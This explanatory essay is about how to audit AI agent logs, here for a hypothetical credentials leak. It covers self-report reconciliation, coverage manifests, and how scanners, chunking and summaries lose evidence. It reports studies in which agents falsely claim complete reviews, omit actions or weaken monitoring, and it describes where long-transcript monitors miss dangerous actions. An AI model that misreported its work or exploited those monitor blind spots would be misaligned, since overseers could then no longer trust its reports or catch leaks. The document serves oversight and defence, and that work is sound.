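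After the session, a script called the reconciler compares the two accounts. It looks for actions that an interceptor recorded but the agent left out, and for actions that appear only in the agent's account, which the agent may have made up. It also checks that tool names and inputs agree, then gives the session a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The comparison is meant to catch errors like one from the authors' deployment, in which an agent reported searching the Montreal region although its request had named Ashburn.

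Vispute and Kadam have tried the design on an agent that diagnoses technical faults, but they report no fidelity scores. Their evaluation section is a plan, and their storage figures come from a stylised ten-step example, so we don't know how many discrepancies the reconciler finds or misses in practice. By design, it can check the agent's actions but not its stated reasons. The shell interceptor would record that an agent ran a script but not what the script sent over the network, so answering the credentials question would also require network records.

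The evidence is better for the general idea of comparing a log with a separate record. Dai and colleagues found the gaps in SWE-agent's transcripts by keeping a separate ledger, which in one test detected 64 of 66 changes they had deliberately made to records. Most companies would have to build such a ledger themselves, because none of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

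Zhao explains why a negative answer needs this check more than a positive one does. A single authenticated email that broke a policy disproves the claim that every email complied, even if much of the log is missing. To support the claim, the company has to show that it captured every email. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway lists four. The log's signature is still valid because it protects only the entries that exist. The company can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth email, because people use the same account and the gateway did not record who sent it.

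Outside records need the same scrutiny. *SherAgent* (2026), on the investigation of cyberattacks, lists common gaps in security logs, including file events that software filtered out or merged because there were too many, and devices that nobody collected logs from. The company's network gateway may show where a connection went, but not what it carried if the traffic was encrypted. Gateway records can still help with the 4,000 missing sessions, because every outgoing connection from an agent's machine should match a call in some transcript. The team can start with the connections that have no matching call.

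## Recording which parts of the log were searched

A negative answer needs a complete search as well as a complete log. A reviewer can confirm a flagged leak by opening the transcript at that tool call, even if the search skipped much of the log. But if the scanner flags nothing, any span the search skipped could contain the leak. The company therefore needs a coverage manifest, a machine-made list of every part of the log that records what the search did with each part, including those it never examined.

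*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for answering "no" when a source contains no sign of something. The source must be complete for a scope that includes everything the question asks about. In the paper's example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and is given a list of titles without the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown.

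Language models are poor at inferring how much a source covers. Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models on pairs of cases that had the same question and facts, but one source was complete and the other partial. The prompt explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning. When the text stated the coverage, the models got both cases in a pair right at least 95% of the time. When they had to infer coverage from the type of source, they got both right in only 6% to 15% of pairs, mainly because they treated partial sources as complete. Larger models may do better, but if a model writes the company's final answer, the team should still put the manifest's totals in its prompt.

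### Why the searching agent should not write the manifest

When an AI agent does the searching, as in Anthropic's July review, the easiest way to get a coverage record is to ask the agent what it read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such accounts are. The researchers gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. Each model could take in all the files for a task at once. The researchers compared the reports with records of the agents' tool calls.

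In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs it claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to use sub-agents improved coverage, but when reviews were still incomplete, agents did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

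The researchers used only five tasks and designed them to demand thorough reading, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work. But a reader who has only the agent's account can't tell an honest report from a false one, so the manifest should come from the software that supplies text to the model.

A manifest can use the test from Smyth and colleagues, who counted a file as touched only if a line found in no other file appeared in the agent's tool output. A filename or a command was not enough. Even this test was lenient, because in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read fewer than half of the lines. They also recorded whether the agent had seen every line needed to identify each planted defect. Agents reported 83% of the defects for which they had seen all those lines, and 2% of the others. A manifest should therefore record which spans of a transcript were read, as well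 as which transcripts were read whole.

### The fields of the manifest

The manifest has at least one row for each span, and a second row if a second method examined the same span.

| Field | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and span identifiers | The session's identifier and the first and last message of the span | Finding the passage, and checking that every message belongs to some row |
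| Content hash | A short code computed from the span's text, which changes if the text changes | Confirming later that the stored text is the text the search examined |
| Method | Keyword match, embedding comparison, reading of a summary, or reading of the text itself | Separating a quick check from a reading |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model, instructions and settings, or the version of the keyword list | Repeating the search, and noticing when it has changed |
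| Status | Read in full, read in part, filtered out, unreadable or failed, with the reason | Finding the gaps |
| Result | Flag, no flag, or blank if the search reached no judgement | Counting findings |

Status and result need separate fields because a failed reading has no result. If the scanner's code stores anything other than "yes" as "no", it records timeouts, garbled replies and refusals as successful readings that found nothing.

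Dubois and colleagues report that scanners sometimes refuse to assess a transcript, and such refusals are unlikely to be random. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out both document tasks but refused all three code reviews because of its security safeguards. A transcript in which an agent steals and sends passwords may be more likely than most to trigger a refusal, so counting refused transcripts as clean could hide the sessions the team is looking for.

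Some existing software records most of these fields. Dubois and colleagues illustrate their guide with Inspect Scout, an open-source library for scanning transcripts. The library's results table identifies each transcript and the parts of it that the scanner received, according to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, a part of the documentation. The table also records the scanner's version and settings, the version of the code, and any errors, with refusals marked as a separate type. It has no field for a content hash, so the team would have to add one, along with rows for transcripts it excluded before the scan.

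Meridian Labs' *Results* advises users to check that a scan is complete before they read its results. But users can complete a scan while ignoring its errors, so the team should also count the errors.

Span identifiers and hashes also provide provenance, the link from a statement in an answer to the spans that support it. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for automated research, where each claim has its own record with links to its evidence, and discarded items stay in the log. A claim that no agent leaked a key has to link to the whole manifest, whereas a claim that an agent did so would link to one span. The manifest should therefore have its own hash. If the team later finds more sessions and searches again, it creates a second manifest, and the first answer stays attached to the first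 manifest.

### What "searched" can mean

The method field matters because people say "searched" for very different levels of examination.

| Level | What a clean result means |
|---|---|
| Matched against keywords | The span contains none of the listed words or patterns |
| Compared by embedding | A model turned the span and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the two lists were not similar enough |
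| Read through a summary | A model found no sign of the behaviour in a summary of the span |
| Read in full | A model or person had the whole text and flagged nothing |

An example scanner in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation looks for the words "password", "secret" and "token" in an agent's messages, but doesn't look at what the tools returned. An agent could copy an access key from a file into a web request without using any of these words, because a key is usually a random string of characters. If the company ran only this scanner, it could truthfully say it had searched all 196,000 transcripts, even though it had searched only the agent's messages in each one.

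A model can also read less of a transcript than its operator assumes. In a long session, the agent's software may compact the conversation, replacing older messages with a summary to make room. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* explains that Scout reassembles the full conversation for the scanner by default, but has an option to scan only what came after the last compaction. That option is useful for studying an agent's recent behaviour, but the scanner would miss a key sent out before then. The search record should mark a transcript scanned this way as "read in part".

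Docent, another tool for analysing transcripts, hides metadata from the reading model unless the user asks for it. If a company's log stores the destination of each web request as metadata, the model could read every message without seeing where a key went. Docent can also pass the model a range of messages instead of a whole transcript. If the range runs past the end of the transcript, the model gets fewer messages than the user specified, and the user gets no error.

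METR (2025) published a dataset of agent runs that separated the 2,690 runs its staff and contractors had reviewed by hand from the other 8,229. METR thought the runs in the second group were benign but stated that nobody had checked them thoroughly. It estimated that 6% of the labels in that group were wrong, or roughly 490 runs, and used only the reviewed group to report how well monitors performed. If METR had reported only the total of 10,919 labelled runs, readers could not have told which labels to rely on.

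### Analysis Plans as an audit trail

In June 2026 Transluce, the research organisation that develops Docent, released Analysis Plans, a feature that records how an analysis reached its conclusion. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that this is needed because coding agents can analyse transcripts quickly but may parse data wrongly or pick examples that suit a story, and the final output doesn't reveal such mistakes.

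A plan is a short program, usually written by a coding agent, with two types of step. A query step selects, groups or counts data with a restricted form of SQL, the standard language for databases. A reading step passes the query's results to a language model. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that each row becomes a separate call to the model. If each row contains one transcript, a reviewer can see from the number of rows how many transcripts the model received.

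Docent can show the plan before any model runs and wait for a person to approve each reading step. Afterwards it displays the query, the prompt and a table of results. If the query includes identifiers, each row links to its transcript. Docent reuses old results only for steps whose inputs and settings have not changed, so clean results from one prompt can't be reused for a different one.

Transluce demonstrated the feature by looking for cheating on SWE-rebench, a test in which agents try to resolve real software issues. The query selected 200 runs in which the agent had succeeded. The analysis found cheating, but a negative answer would have applied only to those 200 runs. A summary might leave out that restriction, but anyone who opened the plan could see it in the query. The sample program in the documentation stops at 100 transcripts, which is sensible for a trial. If the company copied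 the program without removing the limit, it would search only 0.05% of its log.

Transluce warns that each step of the plan can cite only the items passed directly into it. For example, one step might summarise each transcript, citing messages, and a second might combine the summaries into an overview. The second step could then cite the summaries but not the messages behind them. A reader who doubts a statement in the overview has to trace it back through the plan.

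Citations help even less when the answer is negative. An overview that reports no leaks could cite thousands of summaries that mention none, but a missed leak might be in a transcript that never reached the first step. The results table lists only what the query returned. The company needs a second query that lists everything the first one left out to turn the plan into a manifest.

### When a broken search returns zero

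A search can also miss part of the log even when the person running it sets no limit. Transluce caps every Docent query at 10,000 rows and advises users with larger collections to fetch the data in pages. If the company asked for all 196,000 transcripts in one query, it would get about 5% of them, and the model could read all of those without an error.

In the company's search, the first-stage filter passed exactly 10,000 transcripts to the scanner. Such a round number is reason to suspect a cap, so the team reruns the filter separately for each day of the month. The daily counts also add up to 10,000, so the round number is a coincidence.

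*“Not found” is not “does not exist”*, an essay on how agents report failed searches, describes a faulty search by an agent asked to verify an event. The agent searched a chat workspace, found nothing and replied that the event had never happened, although it had. One query had put a person's display name in a field that required an identifier, and the chat service returned an empty list instead of an error. Another produced so much output that the system saved it to a file, which the agent never opened.

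The agent had run a control query, a search for something known to be in the log, to check that the tool worked. But the control query did not use the faulty field, so it succeeded and the tool wrongly appeared to work.

The essay's workbook shows how to design a better control, using four records that each have a channel, a date and a word. A search for "alpha" in channel CH01 on 3 January returns nothing, which is correct because the only record there contains "beta". The control searches for "beta" with the same channel and date, and must return that record. If the date filter were broken and matched nothing, the control would also return nothing.

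Each search in the workbook also produces a receipt that shows the search terms, a hash of the records, the number of records, the matches and whether the output is complete. If a limit cuts the output short, a separate checker does not accept the receipt as evidence of absence. An invalid channel or unreadable file produces an error, so neither can be mistaken for a search with no matches.

For controls, the credentials team can use the sessions where a test agent sent a dummy key to an outside address. It can run copies of those transcripts through the search with the same dates, tags and message types, and leave the resulting flags out of its leak count. If the search is restricted to one department, the copies need that department's tag, or they won't test the restriction. A successful control shows only that the search can find this kind of leak. Estimating the pipeline's sensitivity,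 or how often it finds such leaks, takes many more test cases.

False zeros also occur in software that runs every day. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In each case, something was wrong but all the automated indicators looked normal. One summary function counted checks marked "fail" but not those marked "error", so it reported that everything was in order when some checks had crashed. In another case, the software looked for the code of 67 checks in the wrong field and found nothing. For months, it ran an empty instruction and recorded a pass each time.

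The longest failure was a backup that did not work for 60 days. The operating system was blocking both the backup and the tools Wu used to investigate. The tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Wu then changed them to save error messages separately and to record a denied request as its own observation. In a log search, the equivalent is to mark a file the scanner had no permission to open as "unreadable" and leave its result blank.

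Wu discovered the 67 empty checks by deliberately creating a problem that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass. The company can test its manifest in the same way, by giving the pipeline a damaged transcript, one that is too long, and one it has no permission to read. All three should appear in the manifest with the right status. The faults Wu found aren't specific to personal assistants, but the study can't show how common they are elsewhere, because it covers a single system and only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

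Code-scanning software has the same problem. Palo Alto Networks' *Reference B* describes the results from scanners that fail or do not run during a scan as "absent, not clean". The product's scan record lists detections but not which scanners finished, so the company advises users to treat every scanner's results as unverified. With a manifest, the credentials team would know which readings had failed and could repeat only those.

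### The manifest for the credentials search

A few rows of the company's manifest might look like this, with the hashes left out to save space:

| Transcript and messages | Method | Version | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000417, messages 1–88 | Keyword and pattern match | List 7 | Filtered out | No match |
| 031902, messages 1–140 | Read by scanner | Prompt 3 | Read in full | No flag |
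| 118266, messages 1–900 | Read by scanner | Prompt 3 | Read in full | No flag |
| 118266, messages 901–2,450 | Read by scanner | Prompt 3 | Failed: token limit reached | Blank |

The last two rows belong to one transcript, so its overall status is "read in part". The team can now count the transcripts by status:

| What the search did | Transcripts | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| The first-stage filter set the transcript aside | 186,000 | 94.9% |
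| The scanner read it to the end | 9,400 | 4.8% |
| The scanner read it in part | 600 | 0.3% |
| The transcript was unreadable, or the whole reading failed | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 196,000 | 100% |

The total should match the number of transcripts in the log, with each transcript counted once. The bottom category is empty because the team repeated every reading that had failed completely. The manifest has no rows for the 4,000 sessions without a transcript, so the team has to take that number from its list of sessions and report it alongside the total.

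The 600 partly read transcripts are the longest ones, so they may hold a large share of the text. Suppose they average a million tokens each and the scanner stopped after 400,000, while the other 9,400 average 50,000. The 600 then hold 56% of the text that passed the filter, and their unread parts make up about a third of the total. These parts are the ends of the longest sessions, where an agent may be uploading its finished work. A count of tokens for each status would show how much text went unread, and the team could split the partly read transcripts into shorter spans and scan the rest.

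Without the manifest, the team might write: "We searched all 196,000 transcripts from last month and found no leaked credentials." This is literally true, because the filter did check every transcript for keywords and patterns. But most readers would take it to mean that a person or a model had read them all. With the manifest, the team can write:

> A keyword and pattern filter checked all 196,000 stored transcripts and set aside 186,000, which no model or person read. A language model read 9,400 of the remaining transcripts to the end and 600 in part, and flagged no leaked credentials. Another 4,000 sessions left no transcript.

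The full report will need more than this, including an estimate of how often the filter and the scanner miss a leak. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, cautioned that its counts of agents cheating in evaluations were detections by its current tool, not an absolute claim about any model, and that the tool might have missed cases.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives the number of transcripts behind each result. Among transcripts of Transluce's own coding agents, it found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 0.0% of 3,671, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in 0.1% of 3,627. The totals differ even though the transcripts came from the same source, so a single figure for "transcripts searched" would have been wrong for at least one of the questions. If the credentials team later asks whether any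 agent deleted a database, it will need a second manifest, even if it searches the same log.

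## How retrieval and summarising lose the relevant passage

A manifest lists the spans the search examined, but a relevant passage in those spans can still be lost before the answer is written. Suppose the company's search found nothing, although one session contains a leak. In that session an agent is fixing a build error. At message 1,170 it opens a settings file that holds a working access key. At message 1,212 it uploads the file to a public text-sharing site so it can fetch it from a second machine. The upload command names the file and the site but doesn't show the key. The session runs to 2,000 messages and about a million tokens, and everything else in it is routine.

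The security team will learn of the leak only if the upload command, or some mention of it, gets through the filter, the result cut-offs, the split into chunks, the scanner's reading and every later summary.

### The filter and the cut-offs

A keyword filter for "password" would miss the upload command. A pattern filter might catch the key at message 1,170 if its list included that key's format. An embedding filter compares whole passages, so a single upload among pages of build output barely changes the result.

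*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) traces where a pipeline of this type loses evidence. The system runs a library of prepared queries over security logs and groups the matching events into ranked lists. Each list becomes a chunk, a piece of text small enough to fit in a prompt with others. For each question, the system retrieves the chunks closest to it in meaning and gives them to a language model. The researchers tested eight models on 17 malware incidents, with 94,948 log events and 129 questions, such as which machine the malware had infected. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, had an average recall (the share of correct answers found) of 94%. Four GPT models had between 64% and 69%.

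They sorted the misses into three kinds:

| Kind of miss | Example | Effect of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Query coverage: no query extracts the evidence from the log | A query kept the top ten items in each field and dropped the eleventh address of a server that controlled infected machines | A higher limit closes the gap |
| Retrieval and size limits: the evidence never reaches the prompt, or the answer is cut short | Three chunks were too few for one incident, and a prompt of 20,000 characters was too short for another | Seven chunks raised Claude's recall from 50% to 100%; a prompt of 60,000 characters raised recall from 27% to 98% |
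| Model reasoning: the model has the evidence and misreads it | Asked for a user's account, GPT-4 gave the machine's account | A few more words in the question solved the problem |

Gaps in the queries and tight size limits affect every model, so the company could not recover those passages by switching to a better one. Cut-offs are particularly likely to drop rare events. If the company's filter ranked outside addresses by number of connections and kept the top thousand, a site that one agent contacted once would rank near the bottom.

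Retrieving more text helps only up to a point. Across all 17 incidents, Claude's recall rose from 39% with one chunk to 72% with three and 94% with seven, then stayed at 94% with fourteen. GPT-4o's recall fell from 69% with seven chunks to 64% with fourteen. When Claude had only one chunk, it tended to answer "Not found", often when the relevant passage was elsewhere in the log.

The models did worse without retrieval. For one incident, Cadet and colleagues filled each model's prompt with as many raw log entries as would fit, at most 158 of 3,694. These were the earliest entries, mostly routine start-up activity, and every model missed all of the attackers' domains and servers.

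The recall figures are probably too high for a search like the company's. Every incident contained an attack, the researchers' questions assumed there was one, and they had developed their queries against known attack data. A team that doesn't know whether a leak happened, or what it would look like, will probably miss more.

### The split between chunks

If the transcript passes the filter, it is still too long for the company's scanner, so the pipeline has to split it. At 500 tokens per message, the agent opened the settings file about 21,000 tokens before uploading it. If the pipeline splits the transcript at arbitrary points into chunks of 100,000 tokens, the two messages have a 21% chance of landing in different chunks. The first chunk would then contain the key but not the upload, and the next would contain the upload but not the file's contents. A careful scanner might still flag the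 upload, but it could not determine that the file held a key.

*ChunkRank* (2026) measured how splitting documents affects answers to questions that require facts from several passages. With the documents split into 256-token pieces, the system scored 34.6 out of 100. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read each document whole, it scored 55.1. The documents averaged only about 1,300 tokens and the researchers split them on purpose, so the size of the gap won't carry over to agent logs. On two other sets of questions, splitting made almost no difference.

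The usual remedy is to repeat some text on both sides of each boundary, as *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) does for long legal documents. To guarantee that related passages stay together, the overlap must be at least as long as the distance between them. With an overlap of 10,000 tokens, the key and the upload would still be separated 12% of the time, while an overlap of 25,000 would always keep them together. No practical overlap would be long enough if the agent read the key on its first day of work and sent it on its third.

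### Long transcripts

In the company's search, the scanner stopped after 400,000 tokens of each long transcript. The upload command comes about 600,000 tokens in, so the scanner never reached it. Raising the limit would bring the command into the prompt, but models overlook more in long texts.

Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, tested this with something close to the company's leak. They took a harmless coding transcript and added a command that either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. The three models they tested usually noticed such commands in short transcripts, but none caught them all in long ones. They also tested a subtler case, in which an agent disables a firewall. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcript.

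Models did worst when the action was in the middle of the transcript. In one test, adding 500,000 tokens before the action and 100,000 after it cut detection to 5% for a model without extended reasoning. The same padding reduced detection much less when Opus 4.6 could reason at length first. These models date from early 2026 and newer ones may miss less, but a scanner's results on short transcripts are still a poor guide to its performance on million-token sessions.

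Other studies found the same trend at much shorter lengths. In *StepShield* (2026), the rate at which a model caught rogue agents early fell from 71% in runs of 3 to 8 steps to 47% in runs of 15 to 20. The model did slightly better when it was given only the five preceding steps than when it was given all of them (59% against 55%). In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing methods for finding the step where an agent's work went wrong were right 35% to 50% of the time on short runs and less than 15% of the time on long ones.

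A single bad step is also harder to notice than a session that goes wrong throughout. The detector in *DriftNet* (2026) looks for agents that have obeyed malicious instructions hidden in their input. It missed only 12 attacks in a test of 1,722 sessions, but 11 of those involved one or two bad steps in an otherwise normal session, like the upload here.

### When clean and leaking transcripts look alike

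Some misses have nothing to do with length, because the transcript doesn't contain the information that separates a leak from normal work. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how well a monitor could possibly do in such cases. In the experiments, a user of a service with many customers asks for a personal detail, and an assistant supplies one. The monitor has to judge whether the detail belongs to that user or to another customer. Its score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean sessions it approves, so guessing scores 50%. The limit for any monitor that reads one transcript is:

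best possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

TV stands for total variation distance, a measure of how much the transcripts of clean sessions differ from those of leaking ones. It is 0 if both kinds of session produce each transcript equally often, and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

Xu first set TV to 0 by choosing the user's value and the other customer's value at random from the same pool. All nine models scored about 50%, and no model could have done better. Xu then raised TV to 1 by making each leaked value the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Adding one sentence that told the models to check whether the value was the right type raised the average of seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. So the models had missed many visible leaks mainly because nobody had told them what to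 compare.

When TV = 0, only more evidence helps. Xu gave the models a second run of the same request, with another customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two runs. They averaged 90.0%, compared with 50.4% when asked to imagine the second run instead. Likewise, the credentials team needs to consult the key-management system to tell a working key from an expired one.

Xu also varied the length of the sessions from 2 to 64 turns. Monitors with a single transcript scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, because the transcript contained nothing to find. Of the seven monitors that had the second run and the rule, five held steady or improved as sessions grew longer. The other two were near-perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points and ended barely better than chance. Their short-session scores did not predict this drop. The average over all seven declined smoothly,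 a pattern that no individual monitor followed.

The sessions were artificial and the models were older than those a company would choose today, so the result is mainly a reason for the credentials team to test its own scanner at the lengths found in its log.

### The first summary

Suppose the pipeline summarises each transcript before anyone asks about credentials. It might summarise this one as "The agent copied the build settings to a second machine and fixed the error." That would be equally accurate if the agent had copied the file over the company's internal network. *KVMem* (2026) makes the general point that whoever shortens a history has to choose what to keep before knowing the later questions, and that two different histories can produce the same short version. Nobody can then tell from the summary which one took place.

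Summaries are especially likely to lose one-off events. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that summaries of agents' work tend to overemphasise whatever the agent repeated, whether or not it matters later. In this session the agent ran the build dozens of times and uploaded one file, so a summary might leave out the upload.

The loss also depends on the type of content. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, checked which of the user's instructions survive when a coding agent's conversation is compacted into a summary. In 44 real sessions, 81% of 269 instructions survived one summary. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task. If so, a summary is likely to omit an upload unrelated to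 the rest of the work.

Heavy compression makes this worse. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude shorten a list of 2,000 facts to about a thirty-seventh of its length. Claude could then answer only 40% of questions about the facts. For the other 60%, it replied that it didn't have the information rather than inventing an answer. In a search for leaks, a model that behaved the same way would report that it found no sign of one, even if the compression had removed the evidence.

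### Summaries of summaries

The company may combine session summaries into a daily summary, and the daily summaries into a monthly report. If each of these three layers keeps the mention of the upload with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that it reaches the report is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

A pipeline that keeps 90% at every step therefore loses more than a quarter of what it started with. But the layers are unlikely to be independent, because whatever makes a passage look unimportant to one summariser usually makes it look unimportant to the next. Suppose 80% of leaks are obvious and survive each layer 99% of the time, while the other 20% are subtle and survive 54% of the time. Each kind of leak then faces these odds:

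| Kind of leak | Survives one layer | Survives three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious (80% of leaks) | 99% | 97% |
| Subtle (20% of leaks) | 54% | 16% |
| All leaks | 90% | 81% |

The overall figure is above 73% only because the obvious leaks nearly always survive. An estimate of 73% would be far too high for a subtle leak like the upload.

Later rounds of summarising may also lose a larger share of the content than the first. Zahn and Chana placed 20 project rules in a long simulated conversation and summarised it three times. On average, 91% of the rules survived the first round, 62% the second and 46% the third. If every round had kept 91%, about 75% would have remained. Zahn and Chana propose a rival way of storing facts, so they had an interest in showing that summaries fail, but Salle and colleagues found a similar decline. In their tests of coding agents, about one of three rules against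 cheating was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, although the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Losses varied widely between models, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.5.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) separated the damage done by shortening a record once from that done by shortening it repeatedly. Agents played small text games whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. Some agents played eight rounds and remembered everything. Others formed chains of eight, in which each agent played one round and left a 300-character note for the next. For most of the models, a chain learned about as much in eight rounds as a single agent did in four.

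Most of this loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writer could read the full record of earlier rounds, but was still limited to 300 characters, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. A weaker model recovered 40%. Asking the writers to cite evidence or to list confirmed and open points made little difference.

Liu explains that a writer leaves out an observation that makes sense only beside a later one, because it looks irrelevant when the first note is written. The next agent then can't make the connection. The same could happen if one of the company's agents read a key and another uploaded the file. Each session summary might omit its event, and no daily summary could then connect the two.

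### What the builder can change

The company can reduce most of these losses by reading more text. The table gives rough costs for its log at $3 per million tokens read, the price Cadet and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek V3, which was nearly as accurate in their tests, cost less than a tenth of that. The figures exclude the cost of the text the models write and assume that the transcripts the filter set aside average 50,000 tokens.

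| Choice | What it can recover | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split the 600 long transcripts into chunks of 100,000 tokens that overlap by 25,000 | Evidence that a boundary would separate | 30% more text than without overlap: about $540 |
| Summarise the 10,000 transcripts that passed the filter again for each new question | Details that a general summary leaves out | 1.07 billion tokens: about $3,200 per question |
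| Read the 186,000 transcripts that the filter set aside | Leaks that the filter missed | 9.3 billion tokens: about $28,000 |
| Read each long transcript ten times, stopping 100,000 tokens later each time | Actions that the scanner overlooks in the middle | 2.7 billion tokens more than one reading: about $8,100 |

Overlapping chunks are the obvious place to start because they are inexpensive and keep each reading short enough to avoid much of the decline that Martin and Roger measured. But a scanner given only one chunk cannot connect events from opposite ends of a session. To link such events, the team could have the scanner list every secret an agent opens and every file it sends out, then match the two lists with ordinary code.

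A summary written for the credentials question is more likely to mention the upload than a general summary, especially if the instructions specify what to look for, such as files sent to outside sites. Asking for a list can also help. When Cadet and colleagues told models to list each step of an attack with its time instead of telling the story, the two best models found 96% of the steps. General summaries are still useful for discovering behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. The original text is safer for questions that arise later. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found that word-for-word passages from long conversations supported better answers than extracted notes did.

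Reading the whole log would avoid the filter's misses, and $28,000 may be reasonable for a serious question. Checking the flags could cost more. Martin and Roger adjusted their prompts to keep false alarms below 2% of clean transcripts. At 2%, a scan of all 196,000 transcripts would produce about 3,900 false flags, and staff would need 650 hours to dismiss them at ten minutes each. A prompt about credentials alone should raise fewer false flags than Martin and Roger's broad prompt, but the team should test it on a few hundred transcripts before paying for the full scan.

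Several passes help most when they differ. The readings in the last row of the table would each end at a different point, so that one of them ends soon after the upload. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that this caught more attacks, because the action was recent when the model gave its verdict. Reminders after every tool call also helped with obvious attacks, though not with subtle ones deep in a long transcript. Repeating an identical pass is less useful. It reduces misses that happen by chance, so a scanner that misses a leak one time in five would miss it on both passes one time in 25. But if the scanner misses the leak because the prompt never mentions file uploads, the second pass will miss it too. Pilditch and colleagues, whose package supports repeated passes and panels of several models, warn that agreement between judgements does not show that they are correct.

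For the monthly report, the team should have the model work from the scanner's flags and the original passages around them, not from daily summaries. If the passages don't fit in one prompt, longer notes are the next best choice. For one of Liu's models, in the ten games where its chains lost the most, raising the limit on each note from 300 to 1,500 characters increased the average score from 1.65 to 3.83 out of 5. Raising it further to 3,000 characters brought no gain.

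## Making a model say "not found" only when it should

Even if every relevant passage reaches the scanner, the pipeline still has to turn what the scanner read into an answer. Many systems offer only "found" and "not found", and "not found" then covers three situations that call for different responses:

| Answer | Example from the credentials search | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| It is not there | The complete record of a session contains no tool calls, so the agent cannot have sent anything | A complete record and an exact check |
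| I did not find it | The scanner read all 140 messages of transcript 031902 and flagged nothing | A reading that could have missed a leak |
| What I was given cannot settle it | The scanner read 900 messages of transcript 118266 and never saw the other 1,550 | Nothing yet, because evidence is missing |

The last answer is an abstention, a statement that the available evidence does not settle the question. It also gives the security team a next step, which is to have somebody read the other 1,550 messages.

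### Questions without an answer

SQuAD 2.0 (2018) extended a popular reading test with questions that looked answerable but had no answer in the passage. SelfAware (2023) used questions that nobody can answer, such as speculative ones, and Abstain-QA (2025) used multiple-choice questions with no correct option. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) reviews these tests and points out that their unanswerable questions have no matching answerable version. A model could therefore do well by recognising the style of an unanswerable question, without checking the evidence.

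*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. Larger models abstained barely more often than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than their counterparts without it. They often gave a definite answer even when their reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes the same gap in mathematics, where reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not report it.

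These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the type of question still matters. A log search with missing messages most resembles what Kirichenko and colleagues call underspecified context, where the text lacks a detail needed to answer the question. In one family of models, later stages of training improved abstention in general but not on these questions.

### Two opposite errors

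Most of this research treats abstention as the cautious choice, because an invented answer can mislead a user. In a search for leaks, however, a scanner that answers "not found" whenever it is unsure gives the security team false reassurance, and the team may stop looking.

Telling a model to admit when a text holds no answer can also make it miss answers that are there. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, hid invented facts in Balzac's novels and questioned four models with and without such an instruction. With ChatGPT-5-mini's prompt filled to its limit, the instruction raised the model's score for avoiding invented answers from 73% to 90%, but lowered the share of hidden facts it found from 89% to 72%. That share fell by only one or two points for the other three models, so a team that adds such an instruction needs to test it on its own scanner.

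Models also make the opposite error and invent answers that are not in the documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models with questions about people and details that did not appear in the documents. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could take in that much text did so more than 10% of the time. A model can be good at finding facts and still invent answers. At the shorter length, one large Qwen model answered 89% of all questions correctly but invented answers to about 23% of the questions about missing things.

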